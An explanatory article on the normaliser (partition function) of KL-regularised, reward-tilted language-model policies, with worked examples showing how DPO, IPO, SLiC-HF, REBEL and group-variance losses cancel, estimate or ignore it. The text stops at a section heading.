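# The Normaliser of Reward-Tilted Language Models: How Training Methods Cancel, Estimate or Ignore It

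## What is the normaliser, and why does it vary between prompts?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, then train it further to make its answers more useful, more accurate or less harmful. The second stage requires a score for each answer, called a reward. The reward may come from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a maths solution is right.

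Many of the methods for this later stage aim at the same target distribution. In it, each answer's probability under the model before the extra training is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divided by a number that makes the probabilities sum to one again. That number is the normaliser, Z(x), where x is the prompt. Many papers call it the partition function. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model, and it varies between prompts, by a factor of about 6,000 in the example below. Training methods differ largely in whether they cancel, estimate or ignore it.

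### Reward and penalty

Let y be a complete response to a prompt x, and let r(x,y) be its reward. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems on rewards, a policy is a rule for picking actions. Here the policy is the language model, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the starting model, which stays fixed.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This collapse follows from the goal of maximising average reward, so better rewards or more thorough sampling would not prevent it.

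The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a single response, the log-ratio log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) measures how far training has moved its probability. The average log-ratio over responses from π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective for one prompt is then

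J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The temperature β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the reward dominate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Such values mean little without the scale of the reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) notes that if every reward is multiplied by ten, β must also be multiplied by ten to keep the same balance.

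Besides preventing collapse, the KL penalty has a statistical purpose. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, describes it as keeping the policy near the region covered by the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores deserve some trust.

### Deriving the tilted policy

The full objective averages J over prompts, and the policy's choices on one prompt don't constrain its choices on another. We can therefore maximise J separately for each prompt, as *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) explains. The derivation below follows the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues, with the signs reversed to keep it a maximisation.

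1. Put the reward and the penalty under one average: J(π) is the average, over responses from π, of r − β log(π/π_ref).
2. Take −β outside. What remains inside is log π − log(π_ref · exp(r/β)).
3. The product π_ref · exp(r/β) is never negative, but over all responses it does not sum to one. Its sum is Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Dividing by this sum gives a proper probability distribution, the tilted policy π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).
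4. Put Z(x) · π* back in place of the product. The result is J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

Only the KL term in the last line depends on π. It reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the same identity as a lemma.

The maximum value of the objective is therefore β log Z(x), the soft value of the prompt. It expresses the normaliser in units of reward, and it equals the tilted policy's average reward minus its KL penalty.

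*EXACT* (2026) reaches the same result with calculus. It maximises J using a Lagrange multiplier, an extra variable that enforces the condition that probabilities sum to one. The multiplier equals β − β log Z(x), so Z(x) appears in the solution because of this condition. The derivations assume that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a real network may only come close to π*. A response with zero probability under π_ref also keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

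Taking logarithms of the tilted policy gives the equation from which most of the training methods start:

β · [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

The left side is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, and the right side is the reward minus the soft value. A response gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds the soft value for its prompt. Two networks supply the probabilities on the left and a reward function supplies r, so only the soft value is hard to compute.

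### Three prompts

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, β is 0.1, and the reference policy answers correctly with probability p. The sum for Z(x) then splits into two groups of responses. The incorrect ones have total probability 1 − p and a factor of exp(0) = 1; the correct ones have total probability p and a factor of exp(10), about 22,026. So

Z(x) = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β).

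The running example has an easy prompt, a hard prompt and a rare prompt, with reference success rates of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.0001.

| Prompt | Reference success rate | Z(x) | Soft value | Success rate of the tilted policy | KL of the tilted policy from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 19,824 | 0.99 | 0.999995 | 0.11 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 221 | 0.54 | 0.996 | 4.6 |
| Rare | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 5.7 |

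On every prompt, the tilt raises a correct response 22,026 times as much as an incorrect one. Z(x) determines how much of this ratio comes from correct responses gaining probability and how much from incorrect ones losing it. On the easy prompt, correct responses already hold 90% of the probability, so they grow by a factor of only 1.11, while incorrect ones shrink by a factor of almost 20,000. On the rare prompt, correct responses grow by a factor of nearly 6,900, while incorrect ones shrink only to about a third of their original probability.

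Tilting can change the policy a lot even when Z(x) is small. The rare prompt has the lowest normaliser in the table and the largest divergence. But if the success rate is one in a million, Z(x) is 1.02 and the divergence falls back to 0.19 nats, because correct responses have only about 2% of the probability even after their weight is multiplied by 22,026. The changeover comes at a success rate p near exp(−1/β), which is about 0.000045 here and close to the rare prompt's rate. The soft value is close to 1 + β log p when p is well above this rate, and the tilted policy hardly differs from the reference when p is well below it.

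### The Bayesian reading

In Bayes' rule, the revised (posterior) probability of a possibility is its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence given that possibility, divided by the total probability of the evidence. The tilted policy has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. The normaliser is the total probability in the denominator, which statisticians also call the evidence.

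To make the likelihood a real probability, they introduce a yes-or-no variable O for whether a response counts as optimal, and set the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward (with β absorbed into the reward). Rewards must be zero or less, because otherwise this probability would exceed one. The running example meets this condition after subtracting 1 from every reward. A correct response then counts as optimal with probability 1, and an incorrect one with probability 0.000045. Z(x) is the probability that a random response from the reference policy counts as optimal, which is 0.900, 0.0100 and 0.000145 for the three prompts. On the easy and hard prompts, this is almost the same as the success rate. On the rare prompt it is 45% higher, because the many incorrect responses together contribute almost half as much as the few correct ones.

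Since KL is never negative, the identity J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*) implies that J(π)/β can never exceed log Z(x). In Bayesian statistics, J(π)/β is called the evidence lower bound. Maximising such a bound is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that cannot be computed directly.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate problems, which can go wrong separately. That seems right for the methods discussed here, most of which share a target and differ in how they approximate it. They concede that the interpretation offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β, which strongly affects the size of Z(x).

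### Only the distribution of rewards matters

The grouping that worked for rewards of 0 and 1 works for any reward. If we group responses by reward and add up the reference probabilities in each group, Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the rewards that the reference policy produces. Matrenok and colleagues identify this as a moment generating function. The moment generating function of a random quantity r at t is the average of exp(t·r), and Z(x) is its value at t = 1/β. The regrouping is valid even with infinitely many possible responses, because each response has finite length and no term in the sum is negative.

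The normaliser depends on the responses only through the distribution of their rewards under the reference policy. A chemistry question and a request for a limerick have the same normaliser if the reference policy's rewards have the same distribution on both. For some distributions, the normaliser has a simple formula. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then Z(x) = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the soft value is μ + σ²/(2β).

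Two bounds hold for any distribution. The soft value cannot exceed the maximum reward, since the average of exp(r/β) cannot exceed its largest value. For the lower bound, Zhang gives an exact expression:

soft value = mean reward under π_ref + β · KL(π_ref‖π*).

The KL here is from the reference to the tilted policy, the reverse of the one in the table. It cannot be negative, so the soft value is at least the mean reward. The soft value and mean reward are fairly close on the easy prompt (0.99 and 0.9) but far apart on the hard prompt (0.54 and 0.01).

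Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use a relation of the same form for 0/1 rewards, where the mean reward is the success rate, and conclude that the normaliser carries information about how difficult a prompt is. Their KL term measures the divergence to the policy in training, which stays close to the policy that generated the responses, so the term is close to zero. For the exact Z(x) at β = 0.1, the KL term is not close to zero, so a soft value of 0.54 does not mean a success rate of 54%.

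The temperature β affects where the soft value falls between the mean and the maximum. On the hard prompt, the soft value is 0.017 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. The spread between prompts also depends on β. At β = 1 the three normalisers are 2.55, 1.02 and 1.00, so treating them as equal would seem almost harmless.

Training in several rounds at a high temperature does not remove the spread, though. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds at temperature β, each using the previous round's tilted policy as its reference, produce the same policy as one round at β/N. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore reach the β = 0.1 target, and their normalisers multiply to give the values in the table.

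### Offset and shape

Suppose someone adds 0.5 to the reward of every response to a prompt, a change called a prompt offset. Each factor exp(r/β) is multiplied by exp(5), about 148, and so is their average, Z(x). The two changes cancel in the tilted policy, so its probabilities, success rate and divergence from the reference stay the same, while the soft value rises by 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

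Offsets are common in learned rewards. A reward model that learns from comparisons is normally trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and under the standard models of preference, the predicted choice depends only on the difference between their rewards. The data therefore don't determine the offset for each prompt, so two reward models can make the same predictions for every comparison and still have normalisers that differ by orders of magnitude. Developers sometimes shift the rewards to have a mean of zero, but this is a convention and doesn't change the target.

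The normaliser also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. Zhang's expression separates shape from offset, because an offset changes the mean reward by the same amount and doesn't affect the KL term. In the running example, subtracting each prompt's mean reward leaves soft values of 0.09, 0.53 and 0.12 for the easy, hard and rare prompts, and normalisers of 2.4, 200 and 3.2. Centring the rewards narrows the spread a good deal, but the hard prompt's normaliser is now far larger than the other two. With normally distributed rewards, μ is the offset and σ determines the shape. At β = 0.1, the soft value is 1.25 above the mean when σ is 0.5 and 5 above it when σ is 1.

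No constant can remove this remaining variation, which reflects how far the tilted policy lies from the reference. That distance depends on how rare the good responses are and how much better they are than the rest.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) also encountered this variation in practice in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, where they trained small models to meet all-or-nothing conditions, such as that a Python function compiles. Under such a condition, the target distribution keeps only the acceptable responses, so the normaliser is the probability that the original model produces one. A model that generates text without a prompt has a single normaliser, which only rescales the training step, so the learning rate can compensate for it. When the model takes prompts, the normaliser varies between them, and no single learning rate can compensate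 for that.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) measured the spread as the standard deviation of the normaliser across prompts divided by its mean. The spread was higher for factually consistent summaries than for code, and treating the normaliser as a constant also did more harm on summaries. The theory predicts this pattern, but a handful of tasks on small models is weak evidence for how large the effect is elsewhere. The three prompts in the running example have a spread of 1.39, close to the maximum of 1.41 for three prompts.

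### Why nobody adds up the sum

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text), there are about 10^470 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. Computing Z(x) exactly requires the reference probability and reward of each of these responses and of every response of any other length, and the calculation must be repeated for each prompt. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls the exact update computationally infeasible for this reason. The moment generating function shortens the formula but doesn't make Z(x) easier to compute, because the distribution of rewards under the reference policy is also unknown. For 0/1 rewards, the only unknown is the success rate, but this is hard to estimate on the rare prompt, where the reference policy produces only one correct response in 10,000.

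This leaves four options. A method can cancel Z(x) by comparing responses to the same prompt, estimate it from samples or with a trained network, replace it with a quantity that is easier to obtain, or ignore it.

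## How do DPO, IPO and SLiC avoid computing the normaliser?

The normaliser depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels in any loss that contains only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO and IPO rely on this cancellation, as does a family of newer regression methods. SLiC's loss has a different target and contains no normaliser to cancel, although SLiC is often listed with these methods.

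### DPO

DPO learns from pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of such choices, gives each response a reward and sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ to σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward 1 higher for y₁ gives 73%.

Before DPO, developers fitted a reward model to the comparisons and then trained a policy on its scores. Rafailov and colleagues merged the two stages by rearranging the equation for the tilted policy's implicit reward. With ℓ(y) for the log-ratio, it reads

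r(x,y) = β ℓ(y) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of two such rewards:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = [β ℓ(y₁) + β log Z(x)] − [β ℓ(y₂) + β log Z(x)] = β ℓ(y₁) − β ℓ(y₂).

The loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is therefore −log σ(β ℓ(y_w) − β ℓ(y_l)). Computing it requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference, but no sum over responses.

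In the running example, the implicit rewards under the tilted policy differ a great deal between prompts, but the difference within each prompt is always 1:

| Prompt | Soft value | Implicit reward of a correct response | Implicit reward of an incorrect response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.54 | 1 |
| Rare | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.12 | 1 |

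The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, the top response is drawn with probability proportional to exp(r), then the next is drawn the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. Each exp(r) contains the same factor exp(β log Z(x)), which divides out at every step.

Removing Z(x) from a loss doesn't guarantee that the loss has the right target. The DPO gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the weight β σ(β ℓ(y_l) − β ℓ(y_w)), which shrinks as the pair moves into the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate. That version also avoids the normaliser, but it keeps pushing the two log-probabilities apart without limit.

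In the DPO paper's summarisation test, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The largest models in the paper had 6 billion parameters.

### The reward whose normaliser is 1

Rafailov and colleagues put two reward functions in the same class if they differ by an offset that depends only on the prompt. Such an offset changes neither the predicted preferences nor the tilted policy, so finding any member of the right class is enough.

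DPO can only represent rewards of the form β ℓ(y), which might seem to rule out some preferences. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that it doesn't, provided that π_ref gives every response a positive probability. The proof starts from any reward r and subtracts its soft value:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so r′ belongs to the same class as r. By the equation for the tilted policy, r′ also equals β times that policy's log-ratio. So every class contains a reward that DPO can represent.

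Each class of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains only one implicit reward. Suppose two policies π and π′ have implicit rewards that differ by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every response y. The probabilities under each policy sum to one, so exp(f(x)/β) = 1 and f(x) = 0.

The normaliser of r′ is Z(x)/Z(x) = 1, so its soft value is zero. This holds throughout training as well as at the optimum, because for any policy π the normaliser of its implicit reward is the sum over y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(ℓ(y)), which equals the sum of π(y|x), or 1. DPO relies on the language model's output layer for this normalisation, since that layer makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one, and so the probabilities of complete responses do too.

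Because the normaliser cancels, implicit rewards from different prompts are not on a common scale. Every correct response in the running example has a reward of 1, but the implicit reward is 0.01 on the easy prompt and 0.88 on the rare one. A DPO-trained model can therefore be used to compare responses to the same prompt, but comparisons across prompts mix quality with the soft value. The difference between the two log-ratios also stays the same when both rise or fall by the same amount, so the probabilities of good responses can drift downwards.

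### IPO

Under Bradley–Terry, a response that is always preferred to another must have an infinitely higher reward. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, whatever the value of β, and the other response's probability goes to zero. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this can happen by chance in small datasets. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. They suggest that training a separate reward model is safer in practice because it underfits such data and never reaches infinite rewards.

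Their remedy starts from a more general objective, called Ψ-PO. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a random annotator prefers y to y′, and let μ be the policy that supplies the responses for comparison. For one prompt, the objective is

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

with y drawn from π and y′ from μ, where Ψ is any function that never decreases. Averaging Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y′ gives each response a score g(x,y), which plays the role of the reward. The optimum is again a tilted policy, with g in place of r and its own normaliser, Z_g(x).

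If Ψ is the log-odds function log(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, g is the ordinary reward minus its average under μ. This average depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it leaves the tilted policy the same as the one DPO targets. The log-odds go to infinity as q approaches 1, which explains the overfitting. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so a response's score is its probability of beating a random response from μ.

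Subtracting the log-ratios of two responses removes Z_g(x), as in DPO:

ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) = [g(x,y) − g(x,y′)]/β.

The scores on the right are unknown, but Azar and colleagues show that a squared loss on individual labels has the same minimum. Count each labelled pair once in each order, with a target of 1/β when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. If h = ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l), the average of (h − 1/β)² and h² is (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant. The IPO loss is therefore

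(ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l) − 1/(2β))².

Every labelled pair has the same target gap, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. Stronger preferences produce larger fitted gaps because their labels disagree less often. If 80% of annotators prefer y, the target is +5 for 80% of the labels and −5 for the rest, so the best fit for that pair alone is the average, 3. Averaging over many opposing responses then turns these pairwise gaps into differences between win probabilities.

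When two responses are equally likely and one always beats the other, the winner scores ¾ and the loser ¼, since each ties with itself. IPO then gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 at β = 0.1 and 0.62 at β = 1. DPO pushes that probability towards 1 at both values of β. Azar and colleagues trained both losses on a handful of comparisons between three responses, and IPO stayed closer to the reference as β rose, while DPO did not. Their experiments used no language models, so they confirm the algebra but give little evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

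### Does a bounded score narrow the spread of normalisers?

An IPO score lies between 0 and 1, so its soft value does too, and log Z_g(x) can vary between prompts by at most 1/β. The same bound applies to the running example, whose rewards also lie between 0 and 1, but at β = 0.1 it still allows normalisers to differ by a factor of 22,026.

If the responses for comparison come from the reference policy (μ = π_ref), the average score on every prompt is exactly ½, because each comparison has one winner and one loser. The soft value is at least the mean score, so Z_g(x) is at least exp(1/(2β)).

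Z_g(x) also has a tighter upper limit. A set of responses with total probability a can win at most half of the comparisons within the set and all of its comparisons with other responses, so its combined score is at most a²/2 + a(1 − a). Responses reach this cap for every a when they form a strict order from worst to best and each has a tiny probability. Their scores are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, the widest spread possible, which gives the upper limit Z_g(x) = β(exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.1, the normaliser must therefore lie between 148 and about 2,200, a range spanning a factor of 15.

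The three prompts stay well inside this range. If correct responses always beat incorrect ones and annotators otherwise choose at random, the normalisers are 220, 349 and 151 for the easy, hard and rare prompts. The largest is then 2.3 times the smallest, instead of about 6,000 times.

A weaker tilt causes much of this narrowing. On all three prompts, a correct response leads an incorrect one by 1 in reward but only ½ in IPO's score. IPO's tilted policy has success rates of 0.999, 0.60 and 0.015 on them. With the original rewards, the rates on the hard and rare prompts were 0.996 and 0.69. Halving β to 0.05 restores the original policy, and the normalisers then differ by a factor of 82. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward gave the same factor earlier, because the win probability in this example is ½ plus half the centred reward. So IPO's scores remove the offset between prompts but not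 the differences in shape.

The argument also depends on where the comparison responses come from. If a much stronger model supplies them on some prompts and a much weaker one on others, the average score moves towards 0 on the first set of prompts and towards 1 on the second, which restores most of the original range. This spread doesn't affect IPO's loss, which cancels Z_g(x), but it would matter to a method that used win probabilities as rewards and dropped the normaliser.

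### SLiC-HF

SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) adapted it to human feedback, with the loss

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x).

The first part is a hinge loss. It falls as the log-probability of the preferred response rises relative to that of the rejected one, and reaches zero once the difference is at least the margin δ, which the experiments set to 1. The second part is a cross-entropy loss, weighted by λ, on a target text that is either a human-written summary or the best of several samples from the model. This term keeps the policy near the fine-tuned starting model without a second copy of that model in memory. The same group had earlier tried a KL penalty instead and found similar performance.

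SLiC's loss contains no reference probabilities and no β, so its minimum is not the tilted policy. The preferred response needs to be e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, however much better it is. The table shows the gap that minimises each loss for a single pair at β = 0.1, assuming that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and leaving out SLiC's cross-entropy term.

| Reward gap | Annotators who prefer the better response | DPO: gap in log-ratios | IPO: gap in log-ratios | SLiC-HF: gap in log-probabilities |
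|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 46 | 4.9 | 1 |

DPO's gap is the reward gap divided by β, as the tilted policy requires. IPO's gap grows with agreement among annotators but levels off at 5. SLiC's gap is the same whether annotators are almost evenly split or almost unanimous, because within the margin a bare majority of labels is enough to raise the gap to δ.

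SLiC also uses the raw gap in log-probability between the two responses, while DPO and IPO measure how far the gap has moved from the reference policy's. Suppose the reference gives the better response a log-probability of −60 and the worse one −40, perhaps because the better one is longer. SLiC must then raise the gap from −20 to its margin of 1, a change of 21 nats, even if the reward gap is only 0.04. The tilted policy would raise it by 0.4 nats for that reward gap. If the better response already leads by more than 1 nat, the hinge has no effect.

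SLiC-HF still worked well for summarising Reddit posts. A 770-million-parameter model beat the human-written summaries 86% of the time, up from 45% before this training, but the judge was the ranking model that had selected the training pairs. In a more convincing test, human raters preferred SLiC-HF to an earlier 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in 66% of comparisons. SLiC-HF's summaries were somewhat longer, though, and the two models performed similarly when Zhao and colleagues controlled for length. A simpler variant, trained directly on the collected human comparisons, produced summaries that kept getting longer.

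### REBEL

DPO and IPO need only labels. When a numerical reward is available, a more direct approach is to fit the equation for the tilted policy by least squares. For a single response, this means minimising

(r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β ℓ(y))²,

which is pointwise regression and contains the normaliser. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, started from this loss and removed Z(x) by drawing two responses to each prompt and regressing the difference:

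([r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] − β[ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)])².

If the fit is exact for every pair, then r(x,y) − β ℓ(y) has the same value, c(x), for all responses to a prompt x, so π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp(−c(x)/β). Since the probabilities sum to one, c(x) must equal β log Z(x). The regression therefore recovers the tilted policy, including the correct normaliser, without using Z(x) as an input.

REBEL's target gap in log-ratios is proportional to the reward gap, whereas IPO's is fixed. A reward gap of 0.01 gives a target of 0.1, and a reward gap of 1 gives a target of 10. Unlike DPO, REBEL has a finite target even when one response always wins, provided the rewards are finite.

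REBEL repeats the regression in rounds, using the latest policy as the reference each time. One response in each pair comes from that policy, and the other comes from the same policy or an existing dataset. Gao and colleagues report that REBEL produced better summarisation results than PPO and DPO with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. REBEL also needs less memory than PPO, which keeps a separate network for estimating future reward.

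### From pairs to groups

Many training systems already sample several responses to each prompt. To extend the subtraction to a group of k responses, define

d(y) = r(x,y)/β − ℓ(y).

Under the tilted policy, d(y) equals log Z(x) for every response. Before training has finished, d(y) varies between responses. We can therefore train the policy by minimising the variance of d(y) within a group of responses.

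This is REBEL's loss averaged over all pairs in the group. To prove it, let d̄ be the group mean, and expand the squared difference for one pair:

(dᵢ − dⱼ)² = dᵢ² − 2dᵢdⱼ + dⱼ².

Averaged over all k² ordered pairs, the first and last terms each give the mean of d², and the middle term gives −2d̄². The total is 2(mean of d² − d̄²), which is twice the variance. So

variance of d within the group = ½ · mean of (dᵢ − dⱼ)².

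Every difference dᵢ − dⱼ is free of Z(x) and of any prompt offset, and so the variance is too.

For example, suppose one of five responses to the hard prompt is correct. At the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero, the values of d are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 16. Of the 25 ordered pairs, 8 have a squared difference of 100 and the rest have 0, so the mean squared difference is 32, twice the variance.

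The true log Z(x) for this prompt is 5.4, so the group mean of 2 is a poor estimate of it. This error doesn't affect the target, though some papers make the method sound approximate by describing the group mean as an estimate of log Z(x). If the k responses are independent draws, the expected variance within a group is (k − 1)/k times the variance over the whole sampling distribution. Group size therefore changes the scale of the loss and the amount of noise but not the minimum, so two responses are enough.

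The update is also the same whether the group mean is treated as a fixed estimate or differentiated as part of the loss. The deviations dᵢ − d̄ sum to zero, so any term that multiplies all of them equally disappears. Subtracting only the group's mean reward, and not the mean log-ratio, is a different method.

This loss came to language models from GFlowNets, a family of methods for training a network to build objects step by step, with probabilities proportional to a given score. An earlier GFlowNet loss, trajectory balance, uses a learned value of log Z. In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) applied GFlowNets to the compiler problem of assigning a program's operations to several processors. Each program has its own normaliser, as each prompt does here. The learned value worked badly when log Z differed widely between programs, so they used the variance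 above instead. On real programs, training with the new loss started improving earlier and produced much faster schedules. Their version has an extra term because the same schedule can be built in several orders. The term vanishes for a language model, which writes a given token sequence in only one order.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, by Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), uses the same group mean for language models. Several processors continuously generate and store responses while another trains on them. Training on stored responses works because the variance reaches zero at the tilted policy whichever distribution they come from, as long as that distribution could produce any possible response. On grade-school maths problems, training was nearly 50 times as fast as with the only baseline of comparable accuracy. The speedup comes mainly from running generation and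 training in parallel, which the loss allows.

Their results also show a limit of the guarantee. On a summarisation task, the win rate was 0.82 when half of the training samples were recent and 0.67 when only 40% were. The minimum is the same in both cases, but a finite training run gets less close to it when more of the data is old.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, arrived at the loss from the gradient. Many training methods update a model with a weighted sum of the gradients of log π(yᵢ|x). If the weights for each prompt sum to zero, any term that is the same for all responses cancels, including β log Z(x). GVPO's weights are

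(rᵢ − r̄) − β(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄),

where the bars are group means. These are β times the deviations dᵢ − d̄, so the method minimises the same variance. DPO's two weights, equal and opposite, are a case of the same rule.

The paper proves that the tilted policy is the only minimum if the sampling distribution covers every response the reference policy can produce, and presents this as an advantage over DPO, whose loss can have several minima. The advantage holds when labels are unanimous, but part of the contrast comes from the coverage assumption. Azar and colleagues prove uniqueness for IPO under a similar condition, and show that uniqueness fails if one of three possible responses never appears in the comparisons. Uniqueness also isn't guaranteed for a group loss trained on a few samples per prompt.

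With a 7-billion-parameter model and five responses per prompt, GVPO scored 20.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. GRPO, a widely used method that standardises rewards within each group, scored 14.8%. Over ten runs with a smaller model, GVPO averaged 15.6% and GRPO averaged 13.6%, with standard deviations of about one point. GRPO also differs from GVPO in how it limits each update, so we can't credit the whole gain to the handling of Z(x).

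Cancelling the normaliser does not make good responses easier to find. Five responses sampled from the reference policy include both correct and incorrect ones 41% of the time on the easy prompt, 5% on the hard prompt and 0.05% on the rare one. If all five are wrong, the loss only pushes their log-ratios towards the same value.

The most recent extension, *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), applies the loss to distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. The reward is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference's, with β = 1. The tilted policy is then the teacher, and its normaliser is 1, so it doesn't need cancelling. Cancellation becomes useful when each response's log-probability is multiplied by a weight, for example to stop the student's answers from getting shorter. The weighted distributions of student and teacher then have unknown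 normalisers, and subtracting the group mean removes both.

### When the prompt term does not cancel

All of these results require the responses in a pair or group to answer the same prompt. If y₁ answers x₁ and y₂ answers x₂, subtracting the two equations leaves

r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂) = β ℓ(y₁) − β ℓ(y₂) + β[log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)].

A loss that omits the last term has the wrong target. A correct response to the easy prompt and a correct response to the rare one have equal rewards, so REBEL's loss would push their log-ratios towards the same value. Under the tilted policy, however, these log-ratios are 0.1 and 8.8. The omitted term is 0.87 in units of reward, nearly as large as the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect response.

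In a conversation, the prompt includes everything before the response, such as system instructions, earlier questions and the model's own earlier replies. In the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO, each transcript ends with two alternative replies to the same history, so the normaliser cancels. If two conversations begin with the same question and then diverge, their final replies have different histories and therefore different normalisers, which do not cancel.

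Adding up the log-ratios of all the model's replies solves this only in part. Suppose the model replies, the user writes a follow-up, and the model replies again. A first reply is worth the average soft value of the follow-ups that it may lead to. Under the optimal policy, the two log-ratios therefore satisfy

β(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) = r − β log Z(x) + [average soft value of the possible follow-ups − soft value of the actual follow-up].

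The term β log Z(x) depends only on the opening that the two conversations share, so it cancels between them. The bracketed term doesn't cancel unless the model's reply fully determines the user's message. Gao and colleagues therefore extend REBEL only to multi-step tasks in which each action has a deterministic result.

The bracket can be large. Suppose the same first reply is followed by either the easy prompt or the rare one, with equal probability. The average soft value is 0.55, so the bracket is −0.44 in one case and +0.44 in the other. Two conversations that both end with a correct answer then differ by 0.87, the same error as for two separate prompts.

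Cancellation can also fail within a single prompt if the loss rescales each response separately. Some developers divide a response's log-ratio by its length so that long answers don't dominate. Dividing the whole equation by length also divides log Z(x), which is 5.4 on the hard prompt. The term becomes 0.054 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.027 for one of 200, so the two terms no longer cancel. GVPO++ can use length weights because a teacher's probabilities are already normalised, whereas with an ordinary reward the weight would multiply an unknown log Z(x).

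## What is lost when only differences between responses are trained?

Nothing is lost if the comparisons connect all the possible responses to a prompt with one another, directly or indirectly. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference policy. If a perfect fit to the comparisons makes A three times as likely as B, and B as likely as C, their probabilities must be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because they sum to one. These are the tilted policy's probabilities, and finding them doesn't require the normaliser.

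Most preference datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, often just two. The differences between them leave much undetermined, including the total probability of the responses in the data.

### When comparisons determine the policy

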